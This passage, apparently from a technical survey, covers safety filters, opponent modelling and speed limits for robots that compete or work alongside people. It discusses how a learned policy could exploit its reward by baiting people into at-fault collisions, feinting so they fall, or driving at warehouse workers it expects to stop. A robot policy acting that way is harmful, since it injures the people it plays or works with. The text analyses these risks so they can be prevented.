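All of these filters depend on the rest of the system. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) lists what a filter needs besides correct mathematics: recent estimates of the robot's surroundings with known error bounds, corrections the robot can carry out, and a fallback for when the search for a safe command fails. In table tennis, Ace's stored return path is one such fallback. ContactRL's limit on kinetic energy is simpler still because it caps the gripper's speed without predicting what the person will do.

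### Learning to play with the filter on

A filter can make a robot play badly if the policy keeps issuing commands that the filter rejects. Oh and colleagues' 2025 paper proposes to remedy this by keeping the filter on during training. The filter is then part of the environment in which the policy learns, like friction. If a command would take the robot out of the safe set, the robot does something else, and the policy learns from the result of that action.

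They proved that training with a safety filter need not reduce performance in the long run. Their proof assumes a perfect filter, which changes every unsafe command to a safe one and leaves every safe command alone. Any policy that is optimal with such a filter does as well as the best policy that never leaves the safe set, provided the filter stays on after training. In their simulated tests, no violations occurred during training, and the final policies performed as well as or better than those trained without a filter.

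That theorem covers a robot acting alone. In a contest, the best policy depends on the opponent, so "optimal" needs another definition. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, September 2026) provides one and builds a training method on it, Safety to Competence (S2C).

The test case is a touchdown game for two Go2 robots on a field 5.2 metres long and 3 metres wide. The robots start at opposite ends, and the first to reach the other's line wins. A robot loses immediately if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. Its safety margin combines its height above the ground with its distances from the boundary and the opponent.

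The researchers measure a policy by its exploitability, which is how much it loses on average to the opponent that best exploits its weaknesses. If a win scores +1 and a loss −1, each side averages 0 under perfect play because the game is symmetric. If the policy's worst opponent wins 60% of games and loses 40%, the policy averages −0.20 and its exploitability is 0.20. A policy with zero exploitability belongs to a Nash equilibrium, a pair of policies in which neither player can gain by changing only its own.

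S2C proves that when both players have perfect filters, an equilibrium of the filtered game is also an equilibrium of the original game, provided that both players use only safe commands. A perfect filter leaves safe commands unchanged, so if a player could gain in the original game by switching to another safe policy, the same switch would bring the same gain in the filtered game. No such gain exists at an equilibrium of the filtered game.

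The theorem rests on strong assumptions, including a perfect safety filter, which no learned filter is. The game has to start in a state from which both players can stay safe whatever the other does, but on a field this small, an opponent trying to collide could probably trap a robot against the boundary. The theorem also applies only once training has found an equilibrium, and the training algorithm is not guaranteed to find one.

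The assumption that opponents play safe matters most in a match with a person. If the robot and a person run for the same gap and the person does not turn aside, the robot's filter will make the robot do so. A person who has noticed this can keep running, whereas an opponent who played safe in the theorem's sense would turn aside too. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a reckless person regularly beating the robot. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) includes a simulated example of this weakness, though without a filter. The researchers trained a simulated human to lower a robot's reward, and it learned to loiter near a corner, which made the robot freeze.

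### How Wu and colleagues trained the robots

In the first stage, the researchers trained the safety filter without a reward for touchdowns. They trained a fallback policy to keep the robot upright, inside the field and away from its opponent, and an adversary to make it fail. A third network learned the safety value. The networks received 62 numbers describing the positions and movements of both robots, and the fallback policy commanded the robot's 12 leg joints.

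In the second stage, they trained the playing policies by self-play with the filter on. Each policy received +1 for a touchdown and −1 when its opponent scored, plus a reward for walking that faded out during training. It received no penalty when the filter intervened. To keep the policies from specialising in beating a single style of play, about a third of the simulated games used an earlier version of one of the policies as the opponent, usually one that won about half of its games.

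The robot uses the same filter in matches. At every step, the filter checks the policy's command against a control barrier condition. If the command fails, the software searches for the closest command that passes. If it finds none in the available time, the fallback policy takes over.

### A filter added too late

Wu and colleagues compared S2C with four other ways of training for safety: ending the game at any violation, subtracting a fixed penalty, CPO, and a Lagrangian method. They also tested those four with S2C's filter added after training, for nine methods in all. Each method played 31,200 games of the symmetric version against the others, across five separate training runs.

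| Training method | Wins | Safe rate | Wins with filter added | Safe rate with filter added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 76.5% | 90.0% | – | – |
| Ending the game | 56.0% | 84.2% | 51.3% | 87.6% |
| Fixed penalty | 52.8% | 75.9% | 53.5% | 89.2% |
| CPO | 37.6% | 65.3% | 40.5% | 84.3% |
| Lagrangian | 37.2% | 69.1% | 44.6% | 91.5% |

The two methods with a collision budget had the lowest safe rates until the filter was added. A Lagrangian method had stayed within its limit far better against ContactRL's passive plate, but a collision budget is much harder to stay within in games against policies the robot has never faced.

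Adding the filter made every rival policy safer, by up to 22.4 percentage points, but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. These policies were trained without a filter, so it often rejected their commands. Kiemel and Kröger's robot arms had the same problem when the collision check was added only after training.

The researchers also ran an asymmetric version, in which an attacker has to reach a line before time runs out and a defender has to stop it. Adding the filter after training cut the win rate of the policy trained by ending the game from 68.1% to 46.0%, with no gain in safety, and that of the Lagrangian policy from 63.0% to 49.5%. S2C won 77.5% of these games with a safe rate of 87.9%. This is good evidence for training with the filter on, at least in simulation.

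S2C's exploitability in the symmetric game was 0.11, meaning that its strongest opponent won about 55 games to its 45. The other methods scored 0.54 to 0.75. Some of S2C's opponents had no filter and played recklessly, so it did well even outside the theorem's assumptions. But all the opponents came from the same pool of nine methods, and none had trained specifically to beat S2C, so 0.11 is a lower bound on its exploitability. In *Adversarial Policies* (2019), opponents trained only against particular policies beat them in simulated humanoid contests, including sumo and penalty shoot-outs, even though those policies had played hundreds of millions of steps against each other. A later paper on road traffic describes the winning opponents' behavior as "seemingly random and uncoordinated".

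Designers can also build the aim of the game into the filter. *Winning a Won Game* (2026) compares three filters, each in 1,000 simulated races between small autonomous cars. With a filter that only avoided collisions, the car was safe in 98.2% of races but overtook just once per race, because the filter left it stuck behind a slower opponent. With a filter trained to get ahead, stay ahead and avoid collisions throughout, the car was safe in 98.0% of races and overtook 9.6 times per race. With one trained to get ahead safely but not to stay ahead, it was safe in only 56.8%. A cautious filter can therefore make a robot lose even when it hardly improves safety.

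### Twenty rounds against a person

Wu and colleagues then had a real Go2 play the asymmetric game against one human opponent, with ten trials per role for S2C and for each of the four methods without a filter.

| Training method | Touchdowns when attacking | Safe when attacking | Attacker held off when defending | Safe when defending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S2C | 7 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
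| Ending the game | 5 | 6 | 6 | 8 |
| Fixed penalty | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| CPO | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Lagrangian | 2 | 2 | 1 | 6 |

The CPO defender was safe in every trial, but it wandered across the field, stayed out of the way and never stopped the person. The attacker trained with the same method committed a violation in every trial, so the defender's safety record came from passive play and is not evidence of skill around people.

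S2C had the best results apart from that score. The person moved faster against it than against the other methods, with an average peak speed of 2.1 metres per second when the robot attacked and 2.4 when it defended. The policy was trained only against simulated four-legged robots, so it evidently handled some movements that were not in its training. But it led the next-best method by only one or two trials in each column, which is too small a difference to be conclusive with ten trials, and all the human play came from one person.

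The paper's safe rate counts a trial as unsafe if the robot falls, leaves the field or gets into a collision, even one the person caused. The first two may be harmless to the person, so S2C's three unsafe trials out of twenty weren't necessarily three blows to a person. Still, a robot that commits some violation in 10% to 20% of short rounds is very far from the theorem's perfect filter, which would allow none.

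The margin measures distance, so a light brush and a hard collision count as the same kind of failure, and the safe rate does not measure force. The margin also depends on the system's estimate of the person's position. In these trials the person wore a single tracker, which located only one point on the body, and a foot or a hand can be much closer to the robot than that point.

A distance margin suits games without contact, but it would prevent a robot from playing football, wrestling or washing a patient. The filter could use a different margin, because Oh and colleagues let designers define failure with any continuous function. One option is the difference between ISO's speed limit for the nearest body part and the robot's closing speed, applied only when the robot is about to touch that part. The robot could then make contact slowly but would have to keep its distance when moving fast.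 The published S2C trials don't test such a margin.

Controllers can also reach a low collision rate without filters. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports real drone races between trained policies and Marvin Schaepper, five times Swiss champion. There was one mid-air contact in the one-against-one races, and none between Schaepper's drone and the others when three policies raced at once. The paper attributes the low collision rate to training the policies against each other. Schaepper steered his drone from a distance, though, so even a bad crash would have damaged only equipment.

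### Who is to blame for a collision

S2C's theorem requires exactly one player to be at fault in every collision, so that the game stays zero-sum. Wu and colleagues assign fault to the player who was moving faster towards the other at the moment of contact.

Robot football already has a similar rule in RoboCup's Small Size League (SSL). When two robots collide at a closing speed above 1.5 metres per second, the faster one commits a foul. If their speeds differ by less than 0.3 metres per second, both commit a foul. S2C's rule has no minimum speed and no shared blame. Under S2C's rule, if a robot moving at 1.1 metres per second and a person moving at 1.2 collide head-on, only the person is at fault.

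Speed at the moment of contact does not reliably show who could have prevented the collision. A robot that steps in front of a running person and stops is not moving towards anyone, so the person is at fault under the rule. If a robot with an even chance of winning uses this trick, the person runs into it three times in ten, and the robot wins the game after each such collision, the trick adds 0.3 × 1 = 0.30 to its average score. That is as much as the shove that raised its chance of winning to 65%.

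A perfect filter would never let the robot stop where a runner could not avoid it, because the robot's distance margin turns negative in any collision, whoever is to blame. S2C's learned filter does not prevent every collision, and when one happens, the reward favours the robot that was moving more slowly. Nobody has reported that S2C's robots learned to exploit this. They may have had little chance to, because both players had filters during training and collisions were presumably rare.

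S2C's rules create a second incentive that the distance margin does not block. A player also wins when its opponent falls or leaves the field, so a feint that makes the opponent lose its footing is worth as much as a touchdown. S2C's policies learned feints and sudden stop-and-turn moves. In training, the opponent's own filter helped it stay upright, but a person has no such filter, and falling onto a hard floor can injure them more seriously than colliding with the robot.

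### Can a robot learn to bait people?

The best evidence that a policy can learn to bait an opponent comes from tests of self-driving cars. In *Generating Socially Acceptable Perturbations for Efficient Evaluation of Autonomous Vehicles*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2020) put an attacking car on a simulated three-lane motorway with the car being tested. They rewarded the attacker when the tested car crashed and was at fault under common traffic rules, such as the rule against hitting someone from behind. The attacker earned +1 if the tested car had not tried to avoid the crash and 0.5 or less if it had, and lost points if the tested car was not at fault.

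With ten other cars on the road, the car under test caused 51 crashes in a million episodes without the attacker and 1,172 with it. Crashes in which it hit the car ahead without braking hard rose from 0 to 239. Crashes in which it and another car moved into the middle lane from opposite sides, without an attempt to pull back, rose from 0 to 504. The rate with the attacker was still only about one crash in 850 episodes, but the attacker had learned to create situations in which the car under test broke the rules.

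*Learning Responsibility-Attributed Adversarial Scenarios for Testing Autonomous Vehicles* (Xiao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses a better test of fault, in which the car under test is to blame only if a careful and competent driver would have avoided the same collision. The paper's trained attacker caused collisions that met this standard 88.7% of the time in city traffic, about twice the rate of the best earlier method in the comparison. The result depended on how the careful driver was modelled. Two other models gave 79.7% and 97.1%, and the tested car was to blame under all three models in 73.8% of collisions. At roundabouts, the main model's figure fell to 57.5%.

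Both groups wanted such collisions to find faults in self-driving software, and the victims were programs. People may be harder to bait because they learn from experience, or easier because they expect others to behave reasonably. But the attackers needed only a reward for the other side's mistakes, which S2C's game also provides. Sony AI's Sophy found a way round every hand-written rule for assigning blame, which suggests that designers should expect a policy to find such tricks if they earn reward.

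Under Xiao and colleagues' standard, the robot would be judged by whether a careful player in its place could have avoided the collision. A robot that stops in front of a runner would fail. Applying the standard requires a model of a careful player. Traffic regulators have written a similar model for drivers, but nobody has written one for a touchdown game or a football match.

Another approach is to learn from people how they share the duty to avoid each other. *Learning Responsibility Allocations for Safe Human-Robot Interaction with Applications to Autonomous Driving* (Cosner, Chen and colleagues, 2023) estimates these shares from real driving data and builds them into a control barrier condition. The car can then rely on others to do their part instead of preparing for their worst possible behavior. *Learning responsibility allocations for multi-agent interactions* (2024) defines a person's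 or machine's responsibility as its willingness to depart from its preferred action to avoid a collision. By that definition, a robot that holds its course while a person swerves has taken little responsibility, whatever their speeds. However, a filter that assumes a person will do their share gives less protection when the person is distracted or slow, or is a child.

For matches with people, the more direct remedy is to stop rewarding the robot for a person's foul, fall or step out of bounds. Replaying the round would still reward a robot that is about to lose. If its expected score has dropped to −0.6, restarting at 0 raises that score by 0.6. During training, the designers could instead end the round and give the robot the score it expected shortly before the incident, measured before the baiting began to raise it. A small penalty for every contact, like the one in Sophy's final reward,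 would then make baiting a net loss. The game would no longer be zero-sum and S2C's theorem would not cover it, but the theorem already does not cover a person who is free to play recklessly.

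## Inferring what the person will do next

A safety filter designed for the worst a person could do keeps the robot at a distance, because a person can do a lot in half a second. The robot can play closer if it can estimate what the person will do. Intent inference means estimating a person's goal or next movement from their movements so far. A robot can also estimate how an opponent tends to play over many rounds and, when the two touch, whether the person meant to.

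### Where the person is going

Most methods for estimating a goal use Bayes' rule:

P(goal | motion) ∝ P(motion | goal) × P(goal)

Here P(goal) is the probability of a goal before the robot saw the movement, and P(motion | goal) is how likely the movement would be if the person had that goal. The sign ∝ means the results must still be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose the person in the corridor game is equally likely to go left or right, then shifts their weight in a way that is four times as likely before a run to the left as before a run to the right. The odds are now 4 to 1, so the probability of "left" is 80%, and a robot that acts on this guess will be wrong one time in five. A second, independent clue of the same strength would raise the probability to 94%.

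Waiting for the second clue takes time, and the robot's information is already out of date. If 100 milliseconds pass between the camera image and the motors' response, a person moving at 2.4 metres per second has moved 24 centimetres. Software can compensate by projecting the movement forward, but if the person reversed direction just after the image was taken, they could be almost 48 centimetres from the projected position.

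Projection works better for a ball, which follows predictable physics once it leaves the racket. *PACE* (2025) describes a humanoid table tennis controller with a network that predicts the ball's flight. The ball crosses the table in less than half a second, so the robot has to start moving before the ball reaches the net.

A person's next step reveals more about their goal in some places than in others. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026) gave a robot a list of possible goals and several plausible ways of pursuing each. For every position, the software calculates how much the person's likely next move differs from goal to goal. The researchers call a position where the moves differ most a "critical decision point". Suppose that at the far end of a corridor, people heading left step left 55% of the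 time and people heading right do so 45% of the time. If the robot starts out considering both goals equally likely, seeing a step to the left there raises its estimate that the person is heading left to only 55%. Beside an obstacle, where the figures might be 90% and 10%, the same step raises it to 90%. The robot looks several moves ahead for an action that will bring the person to such a point without slowing its own task too much.

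They tested this in a cooking task with up to 30 possible meals. In one trial, a real robot began with steps that many recipes share and left the person to add the distinctive ingredients. It identified the recipe, a smoothie, by the tenth step and took one unnecessary step, while three other methods took seven to ten. In simulated hide-and-seek, a robot using the method caught the hider sooner than one that explored at random or one that chased the hider whenever it was visible.

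In the trials with real robots, one of the researchers played the person. The method also requires a complete list of the person's possible goals, and it assumes the person will stick to one of them. That assumption is reasonable for someone making a smoothie, but a footballer can abandon a plan at any step.

### When the person stops fitting the model

Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues (2018), in *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions*, designed a predictor that becomes less certain when a person does something unexpected. It gives each possible movement a score *Q* for how well it serves the person's presumed goal, and sets

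P(movement) ∝ exp(β*Q*).

The number β measures confidence in the model. Nearly all the probability goes to the movement with the best score when β is large, and every movement is equally likely when β is zero. The robot updates β using Bayes' rule after each step the person takes.

Suppose that walking straight on scores 2 points more than stepping aside, and that the robot starts with even odds on β = 1 and β = 0.1. The higher value gives stepping aside a probability of 12% and the lower one 45%, so the combined forecast is 28%. If the person does step aside, the probability of the lower value rises from 50% to 79%, and the forecast for another step aside rises to 38%. After a second step aside, the forecast is 43%, which is close to 50%. The forecast now covers more of the floor, so the robot leaves more room. The robot doesn't need to identify the reason for the detour, such as the coffee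 spill in one of the paper's examples.

Fisac and colleagues demonstrated the method with a small quadcopter that flew around a walking person and accepted only plans with a predicted collision risk of 1% or less. *Online Update of Safety Assurances Using Confidence-Based Predictions* (2022) uses the same measure of confidence to update a robot's safety guarantees while it moves.

This approach is less suited to a contest. The quadcopter's model assumed that the person would not react to the robot, but an opponent reacts constantly. The model's confidence also falls only after the person moves unexpectedly. A good feint fits the model until the player turns, so the range of predicted movements is narrowest just before the prediction fails.

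An opponent can also make the robot's clues less reliable. Suppose typical players shift their weight to the left in 80% of runs to the left and 20% of runs to the right, which gives the 4-to-1 odds. An opponent who notices how the robot responds then starts shifting left in 60% of runs to the right. The odds after a left shift fall to 80 to 60, so the true probability of "left" is 57%. A robot using the old figures still calculates 80%, and its guess is wrong 43% of the time instead of 20%. To correct the figures, it has to learn how this particular opponent plays.

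### How an opponent plays

In early work on this problem, the air hockey robot in *Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (2020) learned to summarise an opponent's strategy in a few numbers and predict how that strategy would change from one round to the next. After training against a robot striker, it blocked 91% of shots, compared with 18% when it moved at random. Against an expert human, a version of the system blocked 29 of 40 shots, while a standard learned policy blocked 18. The human always aimed away from where the robot had last blocked, which is a fairly easy habit to learn.

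The robot could also influence its opponent. When the researchers gave it a bonus for blocks on the left, 41% of the robot striker's shots went to that side. The shots were evenly spread against a version that adapted to the opponent without trying to influence it.

*Competitive physical interaction by reinforcement learning agents using intention estimation* (2021) applied a similar idea to air hockey and to a push-hand game, where the players exchange forces directly. The model estimates the opponent's changing policy from a series of observations and represents it as a point in a latent space. Each point is a small set of numbers that the network learns to use to describe tactics. A second point in the same space represents the robot's own policy. Both points affected the robot's behavior, so they evidently carried information about tactics, but this does not establish how well such points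 would describe a person who is pushing back.

*Achieving Human Level Competitive Robot Table Tennis* (D'Ambrosio, Abeyruwan and colleagues, 2024) describes a Google DeepMind robot trained in 17 separate skills, such as a fast forehand or a return of a serve with backspin. Each time the opponent hit the ball, a controller chose a skill within 20 milliseconds. The controller tracked how often the opponent returned balls on the forehand, on the backhand and in the centre, and one of its five rules for proposing a skill was to aim at the weaker side. Another rule, for opponents who returned more than 75% of balls, was to choose the shot that would land furthest away. The controller also kept a preference value for each skill. It raised or lowered this value after every shot, depending on whether the ball landed, and carried it over to later games against the same person.

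The robot won 13 of 29 matches against people it had never played. It beat every beginner and 55% of the intermediate players, but lost to all of the most advanced players. The researchers call the preference values a "rudimentary" model of the opponent. Those values also corrected for differences between the simulation and the real robot, so the match results don't show how much learning about its opponents helped the robot.

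Newer table tennis robots play well with less information about an individual opponent. In *From Hitter to Player*, Dong, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for a Unitree G1 that chooses one of nine areas of the table for each shot. The policy receives the ball's recent positions, both players' positions and the target of its own last shot. In simulation, it won 73% of points against a rule that used the same trained strokes but always aimed as far from the opponent as possible. The policy tended to aim away from both the opponent and its last target, which makes the opponent run.

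The controller has no lasting model of the opponent and no information about their posture or intended movement. On the real robot, it won three games against one recreational player, 11–4, 11–6 and 11–9. If the games were played in that order, the person may have been learning faster than the robot, but three games are too few to tell.

Ace, the table tennis robot that beat professionals in 2026, relies partly on being hard to predict, so the system samples among the nine skills in its current policy, which combine three directions with three kinds of spin. Miu Hirano told Sony AI that the usual mind games don't work against it: "I have no idea what it's thinking". The fencing robot in *Motivating Physical Activity via Competitive Human-Robot Interaction* (2022), which played a contact game, also had no separate model of its opponent's intent. A robot can therefore compete with people without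 a detailed model of each one. However, the evidence is mostly from table tennis, where a robot that misjudges its opponent only loses a point.

### Whether a touch was deliberate

When a person touches a robot, the force gives some evidence of whether they meant to. A collision produces a short, sharp spike, which in the two-body model peaks after about 28 milliseconds. A deliberate push usually builds up more slowly and lasts longer. Some systems distinguish collisions from deliberate pushes by how quickly the force changes. *The path towards contact-based physical human-robot interaction* (2024), a review, describes another system that does this by combining a force sensor at the end of the arm with the currents in the motors.

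In *A Data-Driven Approach for Contact Detection, Classification and Reaction*, Lippi, Gillini and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks for a robot arm, one to detect whether a person is touching the arm and the other to classify whether the touch is deliberate. The software first subtracts the torques that the arm's own task should produce, such as those from wiping a table. Both networks then use the strength of the contact over time, but not its direction. The researchers tested them on the person who had supplied the training data and on four new people.

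| Readings classified correctly | Person in the training data | New people |
|---|---|---|
| Contact or no contact | 93.7% | 88.7% |
| Deliberate or accidental, overall | 89.3% | 81.6% |
| Deliberate contact | 96.7% | 88.8% |
| Accidental contact | 76.7% | 65.7% |

The networks were thus least reliable for accidents, where safety matters most, and misclassified about a third of the new people's accidental readings as deliberate. These figures count single readings, taken every 20 milliseconds, so they include errors from the start of a touch, when the networks have little evidence. In one demonstration, the system took up to a second to recognise a deliberate touch. That is far too slow to soften a blow, and a hand could stay trapped beyond ISO's half-second limit for brief contact in that time. The caps on force and speed therefore have to work without relying on the system to identify the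 type of contact.

The classification can still guide what the robot does next. After a deliberate touch at the gripper, Lippi and colleagues' arm yields like a 5-kilogram mass with a damper, so a steady push of 20 newtons moves it at 0.2 metres per second. After an accidental touch, it moves away until it is about 40 centimetres from the person. The 2024 review lists stopping as another response to accidental contact, though stopping alone would not free a trapped hand.

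If the robot mistakes an accident for a deliberate push, it yields, which is usually harmless. But if it mistakes a deliberate touch for an accident, it moves away, and a patient who was leaning on the arm for support could fall. The robot may also fail to recognise that it has touched a person. *Multi-Class Human/Object Detection on Robot Manipulators using Proprioceptive Sensing* (2025) points out that many parts of the body are hard enough for a robot to mistake them for objects, and the robot may then skip the precautions it would take with a person.

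Humanoids can be touched almost anywhere, but most have no touch sensors over much of the body. *SixthSense* (2026) estimates the location and force of contacts across a humanoid's whole body from its joint and motion signals. In one demonstration, a person pulls the robot's arm and it stands up. In another, the robot treats contact as a sign of danger. Both demonstrations are simple and use set responses, and neither involves a person competing with the robot.

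In a match, the robot needs to know more than whether a touch was deliberate. An opponent who shoves the robot means to touch it but isn't giving it an instruction. A player who stumbles and grabs the robot may pull as steadily as someone guiding it, but needs it to stand firm. A sensible first response to any unexpected contact is to stop adding force. The robot's next action should depend on whether the person is trapped or losing their balance, as well as on whether they meant to touch it.

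### Preparing for the likely move or the worst one

A robot that acts on its prediction of a person's next move can play close to them, but a feint can draw it into their path. A robot that plans for every move the person could make avoids this but has to leave them more room.

In half a second, a person who can move at 2.4 metres per second in any direction could reach any point in a circle 2.4 metres across, which covers most of the width of the three-metre corridor. *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026) makes the related objection that limits on speed and separation can rule out useful physical interaction if designers apply them too conservatively.

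*Deception Game* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) measured this trade-off in simulated driving. A car approaches someone crossing the road, who may be a pedestrian moving at up to 2 metres per second or a Segway rider moving at up to 8. The car updates the probability of each as it observes the person. The researchers compared four ways of using those probabilities, with 1,000 trials of each. In a second set of trials, the person could also make moves that fitted only one type, even when the car gave that type a probability as low as 5%.

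| Planning method | Failures | Average time | Failures with less predictable people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust the likeliest guess | 11% | 4.49 s | 16.4% |
| Ignore any type below 20% | 3.1% | 5.20 s | 3.7% |
| Prepare for every type | 0% | 6.27 s | 0% |
| Deception Game | 0% | 4.73 s | 3.3% |

Deception Game also sets aside any type below 20%, but it plans for the probabilities to change. Before the car commits to a move, the software checks that the car could still respond in time if an unlikely type became likely again. It also allows for a person who hides their type on purpose. With this method, the car was almost as fast as the one that relied on its best guess, and it had no failures in the first set of trials.

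The guarantee assumes that nobody makes a move that fits only a type to which the robot gives less than a 20% probability. When people broke that assumption, Deception Game failed about as often as the simpler method that ignored unlikely types. In the corridor, one convincing shift to the left lowers the robot's estimate for "right" to 20%, so it still guards against it. A second shift lowers the estimate to 6%, and the robot stops guarding that side. Lowering the threshold makes the robot harder to fool but slower, and at zero it prepares for every type again.

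*A Dynamic Game Framework for Rational and Persistent Robot Deception* (2019) found that answering one feint with another does not always work, so the robot can't rely on it. It also found that deception is hardest to see through when an opponent's possible aims look alike.

For a match with people, designers can use prediction to choose tactics and worst-case planning to limit the robot's speed near a person. A robot that predicts a player's direction with 80% accuracy will be wrong about four times in 20. With the separate speed limit, the robot loses points for those mistakes rather than risking a collision at full speed.

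### Feints that make people fall

A robot that expects a person to go left can leave that side clear. It can also pretend to leave it clear, wait until the person has shifted their weight that way, and cut the other way. A robot could use the critical decision points in Ghose and colleagues' work for either purpose, because if it can steer people to a place where they must choose, it can also exploit their choice.

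Feints are a normal part of sport, and S2C's policies learned them in self-play. People may enjoy them. *Using Markov Decision Process to Model Deception* (Ayub, Morales and Banerjee, 2019) found that most users were entertained by a simulated robot that deceived them through its movements. But because the robot was simulated, users did not risk an injury such as a twisted knee when they guessed wrong.

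On a pitch, players often injure themselves without being hit. *Situations Leading to Anterior Cruciate Ligament Injury in Sports* (Mai, Willwacher and colleagues, 2026) combined 39 studies of filmed injuries to the anterior cruciate ligament, which stabilises the knee. Of 1,551 injuries, 745 involved no contact with another player, and only 273 involved a direct blow to the knee area. About half of the non-contact injuries happened while the player was pressing or tackling an opponent, and about 70% happened at high speed. Players typically need around nine months to return to sport. *Mechanisms and situational patterns of anterior cruciate ligament injuries* found that 90% of these injuries in professional women's football happened without direct contact to the knee.

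These figures don't show how many of the injuries followed a feint, and defenders spend much of a match pressing opponents anyway. Feints could still plausibly contribute to injuries. According to *Sport-Specific Injury Mechanisms and Situational Patterns of ACL Injuries*, an unexpected turn in play leaves a player little time to adjust their posture, which can increase the load on the knee. A robot's feint could have the same effect. A force limit, a contact penalty and a distance margin would not prevent this, because the robot never touches anyone.

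Feints also strain the human players who make them. *Fake-cut maneuvers* reports that, in one such move, the peak load bending the knee inwards was 24% higher in skilled performers than in less skilled ones. A robot has no ligaments to injure, so it can repeat the move whenever doing so increases its reward.

Designers could withhold the estimate of intent from the playing policy and give it only to the safety filter. This would not help much if the policy still receives the person's position and speed, because it can learn to infer their intent from those.

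A limit on the robot's movement would be more direct. A person running at speed *v* who has to stop within a distance *d* must decelerate at *v*²/2*d*. At 2.4 metres per second, that is 2.9 metres per second squared if the robot cuts across one metre ahead, and 5.8 if it does so half a metre ahead. The second stop requires a coefficient of friction of about 0.6 between shoe and floor, so the person would slide on a slippery surface. A filter could block moves that would force a person to brake that hard. When the robot feints and turns away, the person decides how sharply to follow, so the designers would also have to limit how suddenly the robot may change direction near someone who is running. To set either limit, they would have to test how sharply different people can stop and turn without falling, and an older player would need a lower limit than a professional.

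## Warehouses and care: conflicting goals outside games

An older player who can't stop sharply can decline to play against a robot, but warehouse workers and patients often can't choose whether to interact with one. Although they aren't trying to beat the robot, they can still reduce its reward by standing in its way or pulling back.

### Who gives way in an aisle

Suppose a robot and a worker with a trolley reach a crossing at the same moment. If the robot waits, it loses 5 seconds. If it drives on, the worker usually stops and the robot loses nothing, but with probability *f* the worker fails to stop and the two collide. The designers subtract 1 point for every second the robot loses and *C* points for a collision. Waiting then costs 5 points and driving on costs *fC* on average, so the policy learns to wait only if

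*C* > 5/*f*.

| How often workers fail to stop | Penalty needed to make the robot wait | Average cost of driving on if the penalty is 2,000 | What the robot learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | 20 | To wait |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,000 | 2 | To drive on |
| 1 in 10,000 | 50,000 | 0.2 | To drive on |

With a collision penalty of 2,000 points, the robot waits for careless workers but drives at careful ones. If careful workers fail to stop once in 1,000 encounters and the warehouse has 300 such encounters a day, the robot hits someone about every three days.

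Workers who have seen the robot keep driving will probably step back sooner, which lowers *f* and raises the penalty needed to make the robot wait. If the policy is still learning, a penalty that worked when the robot arrived may therefore stop working a few months later.

Counting the worker's time changes the result. If stopping delays the worker by 30 seconds, driving on loses about 30 points before collisions are counted, so the robot waits in every row of the table. If stopping delays the worker by only 2 seconds and workers fail to stop once in 1,000 meetings, driving on loses 4 points, 2 for the delay and 2 for the risk of collision, so the robot goes first. That saves the warehouse time, but it still depends on the worker stopping. A fixed rule that the robot always gives way removes that dependence, and at 300 meetings a day the robot loses 25 minutes.

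People may be more willing to yield to a machine than to another person. *People escalate against a competitor labelled human and hold back* (2026) found that people hold back against a rival labelled as an optimising machine. The study comes from experimental economics, so it is only indirect evidence about who steps aside in an aisle. If people do the same there, a robot will meet less opposition than a human colleague would and will gain more by pushing ahead.

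### Speed and separation monitoring

ISO has a rule, called speed and separation monitoring, for robots that should not touch people while moving. The robot must always be far enough away to stop before a person could reach it. *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing* (2026) gives the minimum distance as

*S* = *v*ₕ(*t*ᵣ + *t*ₛ) + *v*ᵣ*t*ᵣ + *b* + *C* + *z*ᵣ + *z*ₛ.

Here *v*ₕ is the person's speed, *v*ᵣ is the robot's, *t*ᵣ is the time the system takes to react, and *t*ₛ is the time the robot then takes to stop. The first term is how far the person walks while the system reacts and the robot stops. The second is how far the robot travels before it starts to brake, and *b* is its braking distance. *C* now allows for how far a person might reach in before the sensors detect them, and the last two terms allow for errors in the measured positions of the robot and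 the person.

The required distance is short for a slow arm. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes a person moving at 0.8 metres per second and an arm moving at 0.3, with a reaction time of 0.08 seconds and a stopping time of 0.15. If the arm slows at a constant rate, the required distance is about 35 centimetres, including margins of 12 centimetres.

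A warehouse robot needs much more distance. Suppose it travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.1 seconds, brakes at 2 metres per second squared and needs margins totalling 20 centimetres. Braking takes 0.75 seconds, so the robot stops 0.85 seconds after detecting a person. In that time, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second, a common assumption, could cover 1.36 metres. Adding the robot's own stopping distance and the margins brings the total to about 2.3 metres.

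Engineers can also turn the rule round and calculate the highest speed allowed at the current distance, as *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) does. If *a* is the robot's braking rate and *C* now includes all the margins, the limit is

*v*ₘₐₓ = √(*v*ₕ² + (*at*ᵣ)² + 2*a*(*S* − *C*)) − *at*ᵣ − *v*ₕ.

The same warehouse robot may travel at 1.33 metres per second when the worker is 2 metres away, 0.61 at 1 metre and 0.15 at half a metre. It has to stop when the worker is closer than 36 centimetres. When a robot and a worker pass each other in a narrow aisle, they may be only half a metre apart, so the robot has to slow to 0.15 metres per second in case the worker turns towards it.

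Many installations use a simpler version. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) describes a laser scanner with two boundaries around the robot. The robot moves at full speed when nobody is inside the outer boundary and stops when a person crosses the inner one. When a person is between the two, the robot's speed is proportional to their distance from the inner boundary. With boundaries at 1 and 3 metres, the robot would move at half speed when a person is 2 metres away.

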